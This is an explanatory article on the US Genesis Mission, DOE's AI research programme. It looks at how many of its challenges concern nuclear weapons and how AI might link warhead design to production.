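# Nuclear weapons among the first challenges of the US Genesis Mission

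## The Genesis Mission and the department that runs it

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to speed up research with artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 by Executive Order 14363 and assigned it to the Department of Energy (DOE). DOE funds much of American research in physics, chemistry and computing, and it also designs, builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. In February 2026 the department published 26 problems as the mission's first targets, several of which concern warheads. Four months later, Sarah Scoles's Scientific American article *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counted seven problems on nuclear weapons and national security and contrasted them with DOE's public emphasis on scientific discovery.

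### What the order requires

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It cannot create funding, and the order that launched the Genesis Mission applies only as far as Congress has provided money. Published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order directs the Secretary of Energy to build the American Science and Security Platform, a computing system meant to connect DOE's supercomputers to scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. The Secretary must also list at least 20 "science and technology challenges of national importance" to address with the platform. The order names six fields for the list: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors and microelectronics. Weapons are not among the six, though the wording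 allows other fields.

Most of the tasks carry a deadline, which runs from the day Trump signed.

| Days after signing | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | The Secretary sends the President's science adviser a list of at least 20 challenges |
| 90 | 22 February 2026 | The Secretary identifies the computers, storage and networks available to the mission |
| 120 | 24 March 2026 | The Secretary picks the first datasets and AI models and plans how to add more |
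| 240 | 22 July 2026 | The Secretary reviews robotic laboratories and production facilities that could work under AI direction |
| 270 | 21 August 2026 | The Secretary seeks to show the platform working on at least one challenge |
| One year, then yearly | 24 November 2026 | The Secretary reports to the President on progress |

The science adviser had a further 30 days to expand the list with proposals from other agencies, and the Secretary must revise it every year. The 270-day task requires the Secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version. The 240-day review covers manufacturing as well as experiments.

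The mission's best-known aim, to double the productivity of American research within a decade, comes from a press release that DOE issued the same day as the order, not from the order itself. Los Alamos National Laboratory reprinted the release as *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). A year later, Zhang (2026) still used the aim to sum up the whole effort in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. DOE's release gave no measure of productivity and no starting level, so it will be hard to tell in 2035 whether productivity has doubled.

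The order calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and adds that the project helped lay the foundation for DOE and its laboratories. The comparison is about scale and DOE's origins, and does not announce a new weapon. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that broadly supports the mission, thinks the comparison is a poor fit even on those terms, because the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis started with 26.

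The order covers national security only briefly. The mission is to "strengthen national security", alongside speeding up discovery and securing "energy dominance". The platform has a "national security and competitiveness mission" and must meet the rules for classified information. The mission will also draw together resources that include "production plants, and national security sites". The order never mentions warheads, weapons or the stockpile, and it uses the word "nuclear" only once, in the phrase about fission and fusion energy. But readers who know DOE will recognise the places, because three of the sites that make or test warhead parts have "National Security" in their official names. DOE was more direct in its press release, which promised systems "to ensure the safety and reliability of the U.S. nuclear stockpile".

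### Why one department holds both science and warheads

DOE's combination of scientific research and weapons work dates from the project to build the atomic bomb. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in 1942, and its wartime laboratories did physics and weapon design side by side. After the war Congress gave both to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran them from 1946 to 1974. They then passed together to the short-lived Energy Research and Development Administration and, in 1977, to the new DOE. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024) traces this history and explains how DOE and the military divide the work. The Department of Defense sets the requirements and builds and operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines, while DOE supplies the warheads they carry.

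Separate parts of DOE now handle the two kinds of work. The Office of Science funds basic research and oversees ten of the department's 17 national laboratories. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for the warheads, works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, responds to nuclear and radiological threats, and provides reactors for the Navy. Congress established NNSA in 2000, partly because of concerns about security in the weapons complex. It made NNSA a semi-autonomous agency within DOE, and the law limits what the Secretary and other DOE officials may do in its affairs. IFP puts the Office of Science's yearly budget at around $8 billion, whereas NNSA received $25.4 billion for fiscal year 2026, including $20.4 billion for weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*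 (2026).

This division affects who controls Genesis. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science, to lead the mission. Brandon Williams, who heads the weapons programme as NNSA's administrator, is also an under secretary, so he and Gil are of equal rank. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026) describes joint teams for the challenges, drawn from DOE offices and NNSA, under "shared governance".

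There is a practical case for putting such a programme in DOE, regardless of one's views on nuclear weapons. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who once worked at a weapons laboratory, told Scientific American that the department already has the laboratories and computers, and that Genesis directs them towards a single objective. DOE's science and weapons laboratories both have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

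### The laboratories and plants

NNSA oversees eight main sites, which the government owns and contractors run. The sites have a combined workforce of more than 57,000 people. A rough picture of a warhead helps explain what each site does. A modern warhead has two stages. The primary is a hollow shell of plutonium, called the pit, inside a layer of high explosive. The secondary may contain uranium, lithium and other materials. The two stages are surrounded by the parts that arm and fire the weapon and a supply of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that needs regular replacement because it decays within years.

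| Site | State | Main part in warhead work |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | New Mexico | Designs the nuclear part of warheads; also makes pits and detonators |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | California | Designs the nuclear part of warheads |
| Sandia National Laboratories | New Mexico and California | Designs the non-nuclear parts and fits the warhead to its missile or aircraft |
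| Kansas City National Security Campus | Missouri | Makes and buys non-nuclear parts |
| Pantex Plant | Texas | Makes high-explosive parts; assembles and takes apart warheads |
| Savannah River Site | South Carolina | Extracts and recycles tritium; site of a future pit plant |
| Y-12 National Security Complex | Tennessee | Makes uranium and lithium parts for secondaries |
| Nevada National Security Site | Nevada | Carries out experiments with plutonium and high explosives |

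NNSA calls the three laboratories design agencies and the plants production agencies, though Los Alamos does both kinds of work. NNSA wants the capacity to make 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River, and the law requires that capacity as close to 2030 as possible.

### Stockpile stewardship and modernization

Between 1945 and 1992 the United States carried out 1,054 nuclear explosive tests. Congress imposed a nine-month halt in 1992, President Clinton extended it the next year, and the country has observed a moratorium since. Plutonium ages, and explosives and plastics degrade, but weapons engineers could no longer detonate a stockpiled warhead to check whether it still worked.

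Their answer was stockpile stewardship, which means keeping warheads safe and reliable through simulation and experiment, without nuclear explosive tests. Engineers take warheads apart and inspect them. Physicists run computer models of the explosion and check them against records of old tests and against new experiments, including subcritical ones, in which high explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 subcritical experiments in Nevada between the start of the moratorium and 2024. Officials and members of Congress have sometimes argued over whether this work gives enough confidence in the warheads. The Nevada site keeps the ability to resume explosive testing within 36 months if a president orders it. The weapons laboratories care so much about computing because, without explosive tests, they have to rely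 heavily on simulation.

Modernization means refurbishing or replacing warheads and rebuilding the plants that make them. For two decades after the Cold War, the United States emphasised partial refurbishment. The Defense Department said in its 2022 review of nuclear policy that this approach "no longer serves our interests", and the work has grown since. NNSA now has seven warhead modernization programmes under way, according to the Congressional Research Service, and plans to authorise early work on further designs. It is also building or refurbishing factories, including a new uranium plant at Y-12.

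Engineers can use a computer model that predicts how a thirty-year-old part behaves both to decide whether to keep the part and to design its replacement. So the technical description of a Genesis challenge will not always show whether it is for maintaining existing weapons or developing new ones.

### Surrogate models, digital twins and AI agents

Three AI terms recur in the challenges, and none of them is peculiar to weapons.

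A surrogate model is a fast AI model that imitates a slow physics simulation. Suppose a carmaker wants a body shape with little air resistance. A full simulation divides the air around the car into millions of small cells and calculates the flow through each, which can take hours for a single shape. Engineers run it for several hundred shapes, then use the results to train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to predict a new shape's resistance in a fraction of a second. The predictions are approximate and get worse for shapes unlike those in the training set, so the engineers check the best few candidates in the full simulation and then in a wind tunnel. Warhead designers have no complete equivalent of the wind tunnel, but they can compare a surrogate with the full simulation, old test data and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

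A digital twin is a computer model of a particular object, plant or process that updates with data from the real one. IFP gives the example of Idaho National Laboratory, where researchers develop digital twins to speed up the development of civilian power reactors. Operators could feed temperature and pressure readings from a running reactor into its twin, then test a change on the twin to see the likely effect before changing the reactor itself.

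An AI agent carries out a multi-step task by using software or equipment. A chemist might ask an agent to find a better battery fluid. The agent would search the published papers, choose some mixtures, simulate each one, send the most promising to a laboratory robot, and use the results to pick the next batch. The order calls for agents of this kind to test hypotheses and automate research. By October 2026, DOE was using "Super Intelligence (SI)" in its announcements where the order and earlier announcements had used "AI".

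### From FASST to the first awards

Under President Biden, DOE proposed a forerunner to Genesis called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST), which would also have brought AI into the department's research. It never got beyond the planning stage, according to IFP. As the programme's name shows, DOE was already putting science and security under one AI heading before Trump returned to office.

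Genesis moved faster, and DOE published its list of 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, eighty days after the order (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges*, 2026). On 17 March it invited research teams to apply for $293 million (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). The Scientific American article followed in June. On 22 July DOE chose the first 278 projects (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026).

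That same month the programme expanded beyond the department. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) presented it as an effort of more than 15 agencies under White House leadership, with a longer list of challenges. DOE still describes itself as the leader. By the first anniversary, the list had grown from 26 challenges to 33 and the number of agencies to 20, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The trade publication GovConWire reported that one challenge on the longer list is for NNSA and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to shorten the time it takes to design weapons.

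## What Scientific American reported and how the challenges are counted

Sarah Scoles's article went online on 16 June 2026 and ran in Scientific American's July/August issue as "Let There Be Weapons", a play on the Genesis Mission's biblical name. Scoles, a science journalist who has written a book about the future of nuclear weapons, writes that most public descriptions of the mission emphasise science, much as DOE prefers to talk about supernovas and disease models rather than warheads. But she finds "a more martial side" in the 26 challenges, because seven of them "focus on nuclear weapons and national security". Under the online headline, the magazine's editors wrote that the challenges "tell a different story". In the print edition they gave the count of seven there instead, according to Magzter, a digital newsstand.

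Scoles relies on DOE's published list and interviews with two specialists outside the government. Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and DOE headquarters did not respond to her requests for comment, so she had no official account of why DOE chose these problems. She also gives no figures for the money or staff devoted to them. Her case depends on what the list contains, so readers can easily check it.

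She describes each of the seven in a sentence or two, without titles. Three "aim outward": responding to a nuclear or radiological attack, tracing radioactive material to its source, and spotting signs that someone is diverting it. The other four concern the American arsenal: old test records, running experiments, safety planning at hazardous plants, and the handoff from warhead designers to manufacturers. She adds that new data for this work will not come from nuclear explosive tests, "at least for now".

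Neither specialist objects to DOE running the programme. Bahrad Sokhansanj considers the department a natural fit and thinks the other challenges are more closely related to national security than they look, since much of the science is dual use. Sokhansanj worries that faster research could also produce dangerous knowledge, such as a route to a biological weapon, and suggests that DOE spend some of Genesis's resources on countermeasures and on protecting its findings from hackers.

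Herbert Lin, a security policy researcher at Stanford University, is even calmer about the weapons work. "AI is just another way of doing computers," he told Scoles. Weapons designers have applied computers to everything they do, so in his view they can apply AI to everything too. This is a good reason not to treat AI in a weapons laboratory as a sudden break with the past, but whether any particular use is wise is a separate question, on which Lin also has a view.

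### From grammar checks to launch orders

Lin places the possible uses of AI in nuclear affairs on a "stupid-benign spectrum". The benign end is an official running an AI grammar checker over a memo on nuclear policy, and the stupid end is an AI system deciding to launch a nuclear attack. Lin says people who hear "AI plus nukes" tend to jump to the launch scenario, but that nobody in the military, the National Security Council or weapons acquisition wants it and President Trump has not suggested it.

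Scoles places the Genesis plans "somewhere between bad grammar and the launch codes". She puts the challenge on the handoff between warhead designers and producers nearer "the scarier end".

It does not obviously belong there. Moving along Lin's range changes both how much the AI decides and how much damage a mistake could do. An AI system that helps engineers finish a warhead sooner may well affect the arsenal, and people may have good reasons to worry about that. But it has no more control over whether anyone fires the warhead than the grammar checker does.

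The two challenges most relevant to concerns about launch decisions are ones that Scoles presents as protecting people. The challenge on responding to nuclear emergencies has the closest wording on the list. In *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, the February document that sets out all 26, the Department of Energy (DOE) says it wants this system to strengthen deterrence by "embedding AI into critical decision loops". Those decisions are made by emergency teams that search for and assess nuclear and radiological threats, and DOE asks for "auditable human-approval workflows". The challenge on tracing nuclear material is more directly linked to the use of force, because DOE wants to identify the source of an attack quickly enough to support "decisive American retribution". A president could therefore have an AI-assisted finding to consider when deciding whether to retaliate,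 and Lin's separate warning against treating AI as an oracle applies to this kind of judgement.

Even so, none of the 26 challenges proposes that AI decide on, order or carry out a launch. DOE also provides for people to review the AI's output or work alongside it in all but one of the nuclear-security challenges in the table below. The exception is the digitisation of old records, where the AI would sort and convert documents.

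Launch control is not on the list, which is good evidence that Genesis does not plan to automate launches but weak evidence about the government as a whole. The military operates the weapons, so a plan to automate launches would more likely come from the Department of Defense than from a list of DOE research problems. Lin's assurance is the article's only evidence about the military's intentions.

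### The challenge on page 12

DOE's February document gives each challenge a page, which sets out the problem, an "AI solution", a justification and an expected benefit to the nation. Scoles's seven descriptions match the last seven challenges, on pages 20 to 26. These seven are in alphabetical order by title, but the nineteen before them are not, so DOE probably compiled the seven as a batch.

On page 12, DOE set out an eighth such challenge, "Accelerating Materials Discovery, Production, and Qualification for Strategic Deterrence", which Scoles does not describe. It covers materials for NNSA's laboratories and plants, which DOE calls the nuclear security enterprise, and includes AI agents that would devise and test ways to purify plutonium. It is the only one of the eight without the word "nuclear" in its title, which may be why it is easy to miss.

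There are two reasons to count it with the others. First, DOE names NNSA in the text of these eight challenges and in none of the other eighteen. Second, when DOE called for research proposals in March 2026, it invited applications on 17 of the 26 challenges, leaving out these eight and one on buildings. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a set of slides for applicants, states that NNSA would address the "security-focused" challenges "through a separate mechanism". The slide does not list the security-focused challenges, but they are very likely these eight.

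| Page | Challenge | Purpose | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Accelerating Materials Discovery, Production, and Qualification for Strategic Deterrence | Develop, make and approve warhead materials faster | Arsenal |
| 20 | Accelerating Nuclear Threat Assessment, Preparedness, and Response | Combine sensor data, simulations and intelligence in a nuclear emergency | Detection and attribution |
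| 21 | Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research | Turn paper and film records, including those of weapons tests, into usable data | Arsenal |
| 22 | Increasing Experimental Capacity at Nuclear Research Facilities | Plan and run more experiments at NNSA's busy facilities | Arsenal |
| 23 | Integrating Design and Production Operations for Nuclear Deterrence | Shorten the path from a warhead design to a finished weapon | Arsenal |
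| 24 | Safeguarding Nuclear Materials from Proliferation Threats | Spot signs that nuclear material or know-how is reaching the wrong hands | Detection and attribution |
| 25 | Streamlining Production, Removing Red Tape, and Ensuring Safety in the Nuclear Enterprise | Speed up safety analysis and planning at hazardous plants | Arsenal |
| 26 | Strengthening Deterrence Through Attribution of Nuclear and Radiological Signatures | Trace nuclear material or bomb debris to its source | Detection and attribution |

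Five of NNSA's eight challenges mainly serve the arsenal, and the other three are about detecting threats or finding out who was responsible. Scoles counts only seven because she leaves out one about making weapons, so four of hers serve the arsenal. A reader who sees only the headline, which mentions nuclear weapons, could easily assume that all seven are about building or maintaining them, including the three on detection and attribution.

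The two groups overlap somewhat. DOE justifies all three detection challenges partly by their value for deterrence, and it expects the old test records to help with treaty verification as well as with warheads. The last column therefore gives each challenge's main use according to DOE's description, and another reader might classify one or two differently.

### Other people's counts

Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, read the same document differently. It counted three challenges on weapons and deterrence: emergency response, the handoff between design and production, and the tracing of nuclear material. It classed another seven as civil nuclear work. Three of those seven are civil (power reactors, fusion and the clean-up of nuclear waste), but the other four are NNSA challenges on old records, experiments, proliferation and safety paperwork. The magazine put the page 12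 challenge in neither group.

*DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026), from the American Nuclear Society's Nuclear News, similarly named five challenges as related to nuclear energy. Three of the five are NNSA's challenges on records, experiments and safety paperwork.

A civil label is defensible for the proliferation challenge, since inspectors have to watch the fuel supply of ordinary power stations and DOE links the challenge to growing demand for civilian reactors. The label is much harder to defend for the other three. DOE ties the records to "nuclear weapon tests", the experiments to stockpile stewardship, and the safety paperwork to NNSA's "modernization and production mission". Nuclear Engineering International even reprinted some of these phrases under its civil heading. The most likely explanation is that the titles misled people,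 since "Nuclear Research Facilities" and "Nuclear Enterprise" could also refer to reactors. DOE's February press release did not clarify this either. Of its nine example challenges, only the records challenge belongs to NNSA, and DOE described it as a database of nuclear research for "future energy and security decisions", without mentioning weapons.

IFP sorted the 26 challenges by the kind of benefit expected from them. It put six under national security: five NNSA challenges and the one on critical minerals. It placed the experiments under basic science, the safety paperwork under cost reduction, and the old records in a category of their own. IFP warns that its groups overlap. The grouping is reasonable for advising DOE on narrowing its goals, which was IFP's purpose, but it does not measure how much of the list is for weapons.

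Elsewhere in the same report, IFP is blunter than Scoles, listing "deploying more and better nuclear weapons" among the aims of the challenges. DOE's text supports "better" and "faster", since DOE promises "new weapons systems" in a fraction of the usual time and cost. "More" is IFP's own interpretation, because DOE doesn't state in the challenges how many warheads it wants.

The phrase "national security", which Scoles uses in her count, is part of the trouble. It appears in the text of ten challenges in the February document. Five are NNSA's and five are civilian: critical minerals, nuclear power, microelectronics, robotic laboratories and the design of new materials. The phrase does not appear in three other NNSA challenges, including the one that covers plutonium. In its March slides, DOE illustrated its "National Security" theme with critical materials, advanced manufacturing and materials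 for "defense and industry", and did not mention warheads there.

The choice of definition moves the result a long way.

| What counts | Challenges | Share of the 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and deterrence, as Nuclear Engineering International sorts them | 3 | 12% |
| Work mainly for the arsenal | 5 | 19% |
| National security, as IFP sorts them | 6 | 23% |
| Nuclear weapons and national security, as Scientific American counts them | 7 | 27% |
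| DOE names NNSA in the text | 8 | 31% |
| DOE uses the phrase "national security" in the text | 10 | 38% |
| DOE names NNSA or uses the phrase "national security" | 13 | 50% |

The best way to identify the nuclear-security work is to look for challenges that name NNSA, because anyone who applies that rule will get the same answer. Five is the better figure for the narrower category of challenges about American warheads. By either count, Scoles is right that a substantial part of the list is military, though most of it is about other things.

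The 31% share is large for a programme that officials present as a way to speed up scientific discovery, but modest for DOE, where NNSA's yearly budget is about three times that of the Office of Science. The figure also weights every challenge equally, so a project to scan old documents counts as much as one to reorganise warhead production.

### How the July list changed the numbers

The problem with counting became clearer in July 2026, when the government expanded the list to 33 challenges. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, which sets out the longer list, includes six challenges that concern nuclear weapons or nuclear threats. That is 18% of the total, down from 31% before the expansion.

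The lower share does not mean that weapons work shrank. Officials combined much of the February material on experiments, old records, and design and production into a single challenge, "Accelerating Experimental, Design, Production, and Nuclear Deterrence Outcomes". The safety paperwork no longer has a separate entry. Officials also added a challenge on designing conventional and nuclear weapon components and complete systems, with the stated goal of cutting development "from years to months". FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) highlighted this challenge as new. Most of the other additions came from agencies such as the health department and NASA, which increased the total without taking anything away from NNSA.

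The full list puts the new weapons challenge under "Protecting the Nation from Emerging Threats", with the other nuclear challenges, but the White House's announcement of the same list put it under "Building American Industrial Strength", beside microelectronics and industrial biology. The White House said the challenge would help with large metal castings and forgings.

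## Linking warhead design to warhead production

Of the eight NNSA challenges, "Integrating Design and Production Operations for Nuclear Deterrence" is the most plainly about new weapons. The Department of Energy (DOE) wants to supply the armed forces with "new weapons systems" in "a fraction of the traditional time and cost", and promises "nothing short of a revolution in weapons design and production". DOE says the obstacle is a "slow and inefficient" handoff from the laboratories that design warheads to the plants that make them. It doesn't estimate how much time the handoff wastes or how much AI would save, though it sets numerical targets elsewhere in the same document, such as deploying civilian reactors at least twice as fast.

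### How a design moves from laboratory to plant

A warhead programme has three broad stages. Engineers compare options, then develop the design and the means of making it, and finally produce it in quantity. NNSA managers review the work before letting it move on. Teams of specialists from the laboratories and plants each take a major component, and a single programme can have more than 40 teams. This account comes from *Assessments of Nuclear Weapon Acquisitions* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

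Problems often start when a part moves from the laboratory to the production plant. A laboratory may be able to make a few copies in a small workshop, but a plant has to make many identical ones and show that they meet acceptance requirements. If the plant's machines cannot hold the required dimensions, or nobody has made the material for thirty years, the design goes back to the laboratory. The designers change it, and both sites repeat their checks. Laura McGill, the director of Sandia, writes in Roberts's collection *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025) that there are usually three to five design rounds.

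NNSA officials told GAO that success in a laboratory workshop can lead programmes to set optimistic schedules. NNSA rates technologies on a nine-step scale of readiness and wants the critical ones to reach step five before development begins. When the B61-12 bomb entered development, 12 of the 37 technologies that NNSA's cost office tracked had reached step five. For the W80-4, a cruise missile warhead, 5 of 42 had. The current version of the rule did not exist when the two programmes began, so the comparison is a little harsh, but the figures show how much manufacturing work remained.

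Slow development can also leave warheads less safe than they could be. Los Alamos developed a new detonation technology to make warheads safer and more secure, but some programmes used older technology, partly because the laboratory ran out of time to get the new one ready.

Some of the delay comes from how the laboratories and plants share authority. In 2022 an internal NNSA review found that their roles were unclear and unbalanced, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025). The review also found that the laboratories were too conservative about testing and too restrictive in their designs, because they sought perfection instead of just meeting the requirements. It recommended giving the plants and laboratories more equal authority and accountability. Even if software shows a designer that a part is hard to make, someone still needs the authority to insist on a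 change.

One of the costliest recent delays came from a faulty commercial part and had little to do with the handoff from design to production. Two programmes had bought the part before NNSA found problems with it, and replacing it delayed them by 12 to 18 months and added about $850 million to their combined cost. An independent review team put some of the blame on insufficient federal oversight of contractors. A better link between laboratory and plant would have helped only if the shared data had included the right tests of that part.

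### The enterprise twin, step by step

DOE's answer is a "nuclear security enterprise twin". DOE describes several kinds of software that would work together on shared data, rather than one model of the whole weapons complex. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory wants a light metal bracket to hold a box of electronics steady in flight.

1. The laboratory and the plant put their drawings, test results and machine records into common formats, with a record of where each item came from.
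2. A surrogate model predicts how the bracket will stand up to vibration. DOE wants "physics-constrained" surrogates, whose predictions must respect known physical laws. This makes absurd answers less likely where data is thin.
3. A digital twin of the production line predicts how well the plant can make the bracket. In this case it predicts that a thin edge will warp in one bracket out of five.
4. An AI agent thickens the edge slightly, runs the surrogate to check that the bracket still works, runs the production twin to see whether fewer will warp, and tries again. DOE describes this as adjusting design and manufacturing together "in a closed loop".
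5. Engineers from both sites examine the best few versions and run the full simulation. The plant then makes trial parts.

The designer would learn about the warped edge within hours, before anyone had ordered tooling. Fewer failed trial parts would also free machine time at the plants. McGill says development teams already compete for that time with programmes in full production.

The last component is an "AI-integrated Certification Environment". Certification is the formal judgement that a weapon meets its requirements. Much of the evidence is now in documents, so when designers change a part, engineers have to find and revise the reports that depend on it. A model-based system would link the requirements, design, simulations and measurements, so that changing one would flag the others. McGill describes how this could work on a production line. When a sensor detects a small flaw, engineers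 would immediately check it against the design model to decide whether the part is still good enough, before they stop the line or scrap anything.

Parts of this system predate Genesis. Livermore has built a digital twin of a part during manufacture, using sensor data to record the part as made, which can differ slightly from the drawing. Livermore and the Kansas City plant also share a workshop where they develop ways to print polymer parts for warheads. But Livermore's director, Kim Budil, writes that the process still relies mostly on paper and that the sites have not yet made essential decisions about hardware, networks and software. DOE says carmakers and shipbuilders could use the results of the challenge. For now, the weapons complex mostly borrows from industry, since McGill wants it to catch up with methods that commercial manufacturers already use.

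DOE's safeguards require the models to be "validated and uncertainty-aware", which means that engineers check them against real results and each prediction comes with an estimate of its possible error. People must also stay involved in the workflow, controls must be auditable, data must be traceable, and the system must respect the different levels of classification.

These requirements are sensible because an agent that searches thousands of designs for the best predicted score will tend to find designs whose predicted scores are too high. Without nuclear explosive tests, warhead engineers have fewer chances than a carmaker to catch such mistakes. DOE does not specify who would approve a design, how large an error would be acceptable, or whether anyone outside the programme would check the models. The safety of the system depends on these details, though a one-page summary may not be the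 place for them.

### Where faster reviews stop helping

A hypothetical schedule shows how much time a better handoff could save. In this example, a part needs four rounds of design. In each round, the laboratory works on the design for four months, the plant reviews it for three, making tooling and trial parts takes five, and testing takes two. Each round takes 14 months, so all four take 56. The plant will make the part in a new building that opens in month 50. Once the design is settled and the building is open, the plant needs another 12 months to prove that it can make the part reliably.

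Now suppose the twin cuts the plant's review from three months to one, and then also catches enough problems to save a whole round.

| Invented case | Design settled | Building opens | First approved parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rounds, three-month reviews | Month 56 | Month 50 | Month 68 |
| Four rounds, one-month reviews | Month 48 | Month 50 | Month 62 |
| Three rounds, one-month reviews | Month 36 | Month 50 | Month 62 |
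| Three rounds, one-month reviews, building a year late | Month 36 | Month 62 | Month 74 |

The twin takes 20 months off the design work but only six off the delivery date, because the design is settled in month 36 and the building does not open until month 50. If the building opens a year late, the parts arrive in month 74 with or without the twin. Saving a round still lowers costs and gives engineers time for more tests. McGill points out that the slowest parts of a warhead determine its schedule, so speeding up the others would not bring the weapon forward.

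NNSA's construction projects often run late and over budget. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports that cost overruns on major projects grew from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion by June 2025, while combined delays grew from 9 years to 30. GAO found that eight of 12 major projects at an earlier stage were on hold, had design changes or design problems, or were being reviewed for the problems' effects on cost and schedule.

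Missile delays can also hold up a warhead. The Sentinel, the new land-based missile that will carry the W87-1 warhead, is over budget and behind schedule. Air Force officials expected this to delay flight tests, possibly by a year or more, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Finds Issues with Program Management of Nuclear Warheads*. Modelling may help here more than the invented schedule suggests. Budil writes that Livermore and Sandia have combined simulations with other experiments and test flights to keep the warhead on track, which could put off the need for full-scale flight tests by several years.

 

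The W93, a new warhead for submarine missiles, faces a similar wait. NNSA officials told GAO that the programme would have no flight data until March 2027 on the Navy's new re-entry body, the shell that carries the warhead down through the atmosphere.

An estimate from inside the weapons complex also falls short of DOE's promise. McGill cites a 2022 report by NNSA's Science Council, which calculated that better engineering methods could shorten warhead programmes by 1.6 to 4.3 years. Refurbishing a warhead now takes 10 to 12 years, so it would still take 57% to 87% as long as it does now. AI has improved greatly since 2022 and may well beat that estimate for design work, but it will do much less to speed up the construction of plutonium facilities.

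### The warhead schedules in 2026

Most of the dates below come from the *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), which NNSA's administrator presented to a House subcommittee in April.

| Weapon | Carried by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| B61-12 bomb | Bombers and fighters | Delivered |
| B61-13 bomb | Aircraft | First unit in May 2025, almost a year early |
| W88 Alteration 370 | Submarine missile | Last unit in December 2025 |
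| W80-4 | Air-launched cruise missile | First complete warhead due in 2027 |
| W80-5 | Sea-launched cruise missile | In development |
| W87-1 | Sentinel land-based missile | First unit due in the early 2030s |
| W93 | Submarine missile | Production due to start in the mid-2030s |

Most of these are changes to existing designs. Of the five programmes that GAO assessed in 2024, only the W93 was going through the procedure for new weapons, which NNSA and the military have not used from start to finish since the Cold War. DOE's phrase "new weapons systems" could therefore cover both newly made versions of old designs and new designs.

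Programmes that have barely started have the most to gain from the twin. It would probably arrive too late to change much of the W87-1's early design. The W93 could gain more, since NNSA plans to move it into development engineering in fiscal year 2027 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*).

NNSA has grouped many of these under Rapid and Advanced Capabilities, a programme for assessing, designing and demonstrating new weapons. A team that NNSA set up in 2025 aims to demonstrate a new system within two years and give the military a usable version within another two, if Congress authorises it. Liang finds hints of three new weapons in the budget request: an air-delivered weapon that is probably a modern bunker-buster, a system with the placeholder name WXX, and a future warhead for submarines.

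Four years would be a fraction of the usual time, but the plan for reaching that goal relies heavily on management. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, recommends a short chain of command, early agreement with the military on requirements, and small numbers of weapons that do not need to last for decades. NNSA built the B61-13 on the B61-12's production line, which shows how much existing work can help. Small batches also put less strain on the plants, so a twin could help more with a few specialised weapons than with replacing a large part of the arsenal.

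Williams connects Genesis to this work more generally, testifying that NNSA will invest in computing projects to speed up the "discovery, optimization, and manufacture of new materials and weapons designs". This supports the view that NNSA wants AI to help design weapons as well as maintain existing ones, though Williams does not say the four-year goal depends on it.

### The argument over faster weapons

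The case for speed begins with Russia and China. Williams told Congress that the United States faces two nuclear rivals nearly as strong as itself for the first time. Russia is developing unusual new weapons and has repeatedly threatened nuclear escalation over Ukraine. The US military expects that China could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and China has refused to join talks on reducing nuclear dangers. New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, expired in February 2026. According to the argument for speed, if American weapons take more than a decade to develop, they will be designed for threats that are already out of date.

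Mason adds that a faster American programme could help to prevent proliferation, because allies that stop trusting American protection might build their own nuclear weapons. Budil argues that being able to respond quickly would also spare the United States from destabilising crash programmes when a threat appears.

The age of the plants is the other part of the case. Y-12 still processes uranium in a Manhattan Project building, and Pantex has explosives facilities from the Second World War. David Beck, who now runs NNSA's weapons programmes, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Advance Policy Questions for David Beck* that the agency's greatest challenge was replacing failing infrastructure while modernizing warheads. He also said AI could give the United States a continued advantage in designing and manufacturing nuclear weapons.

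Old plants are a good reason to build new ones and to stop wasting machine time on parts that will not work. They are a much weaker reason to add new types of weapon, which would need the same crowded plants, and McGill writes that the current programmes are already pushing the limits of the complex. During the Cold War, weapons took about three years to go from full-scale engineering to first production, but a better handoff from design to production may not be enough to match that pace. Mason notes that the country then had a far larger complex, with 50 sites by 1975, and could carry out nuclear explosive tests.

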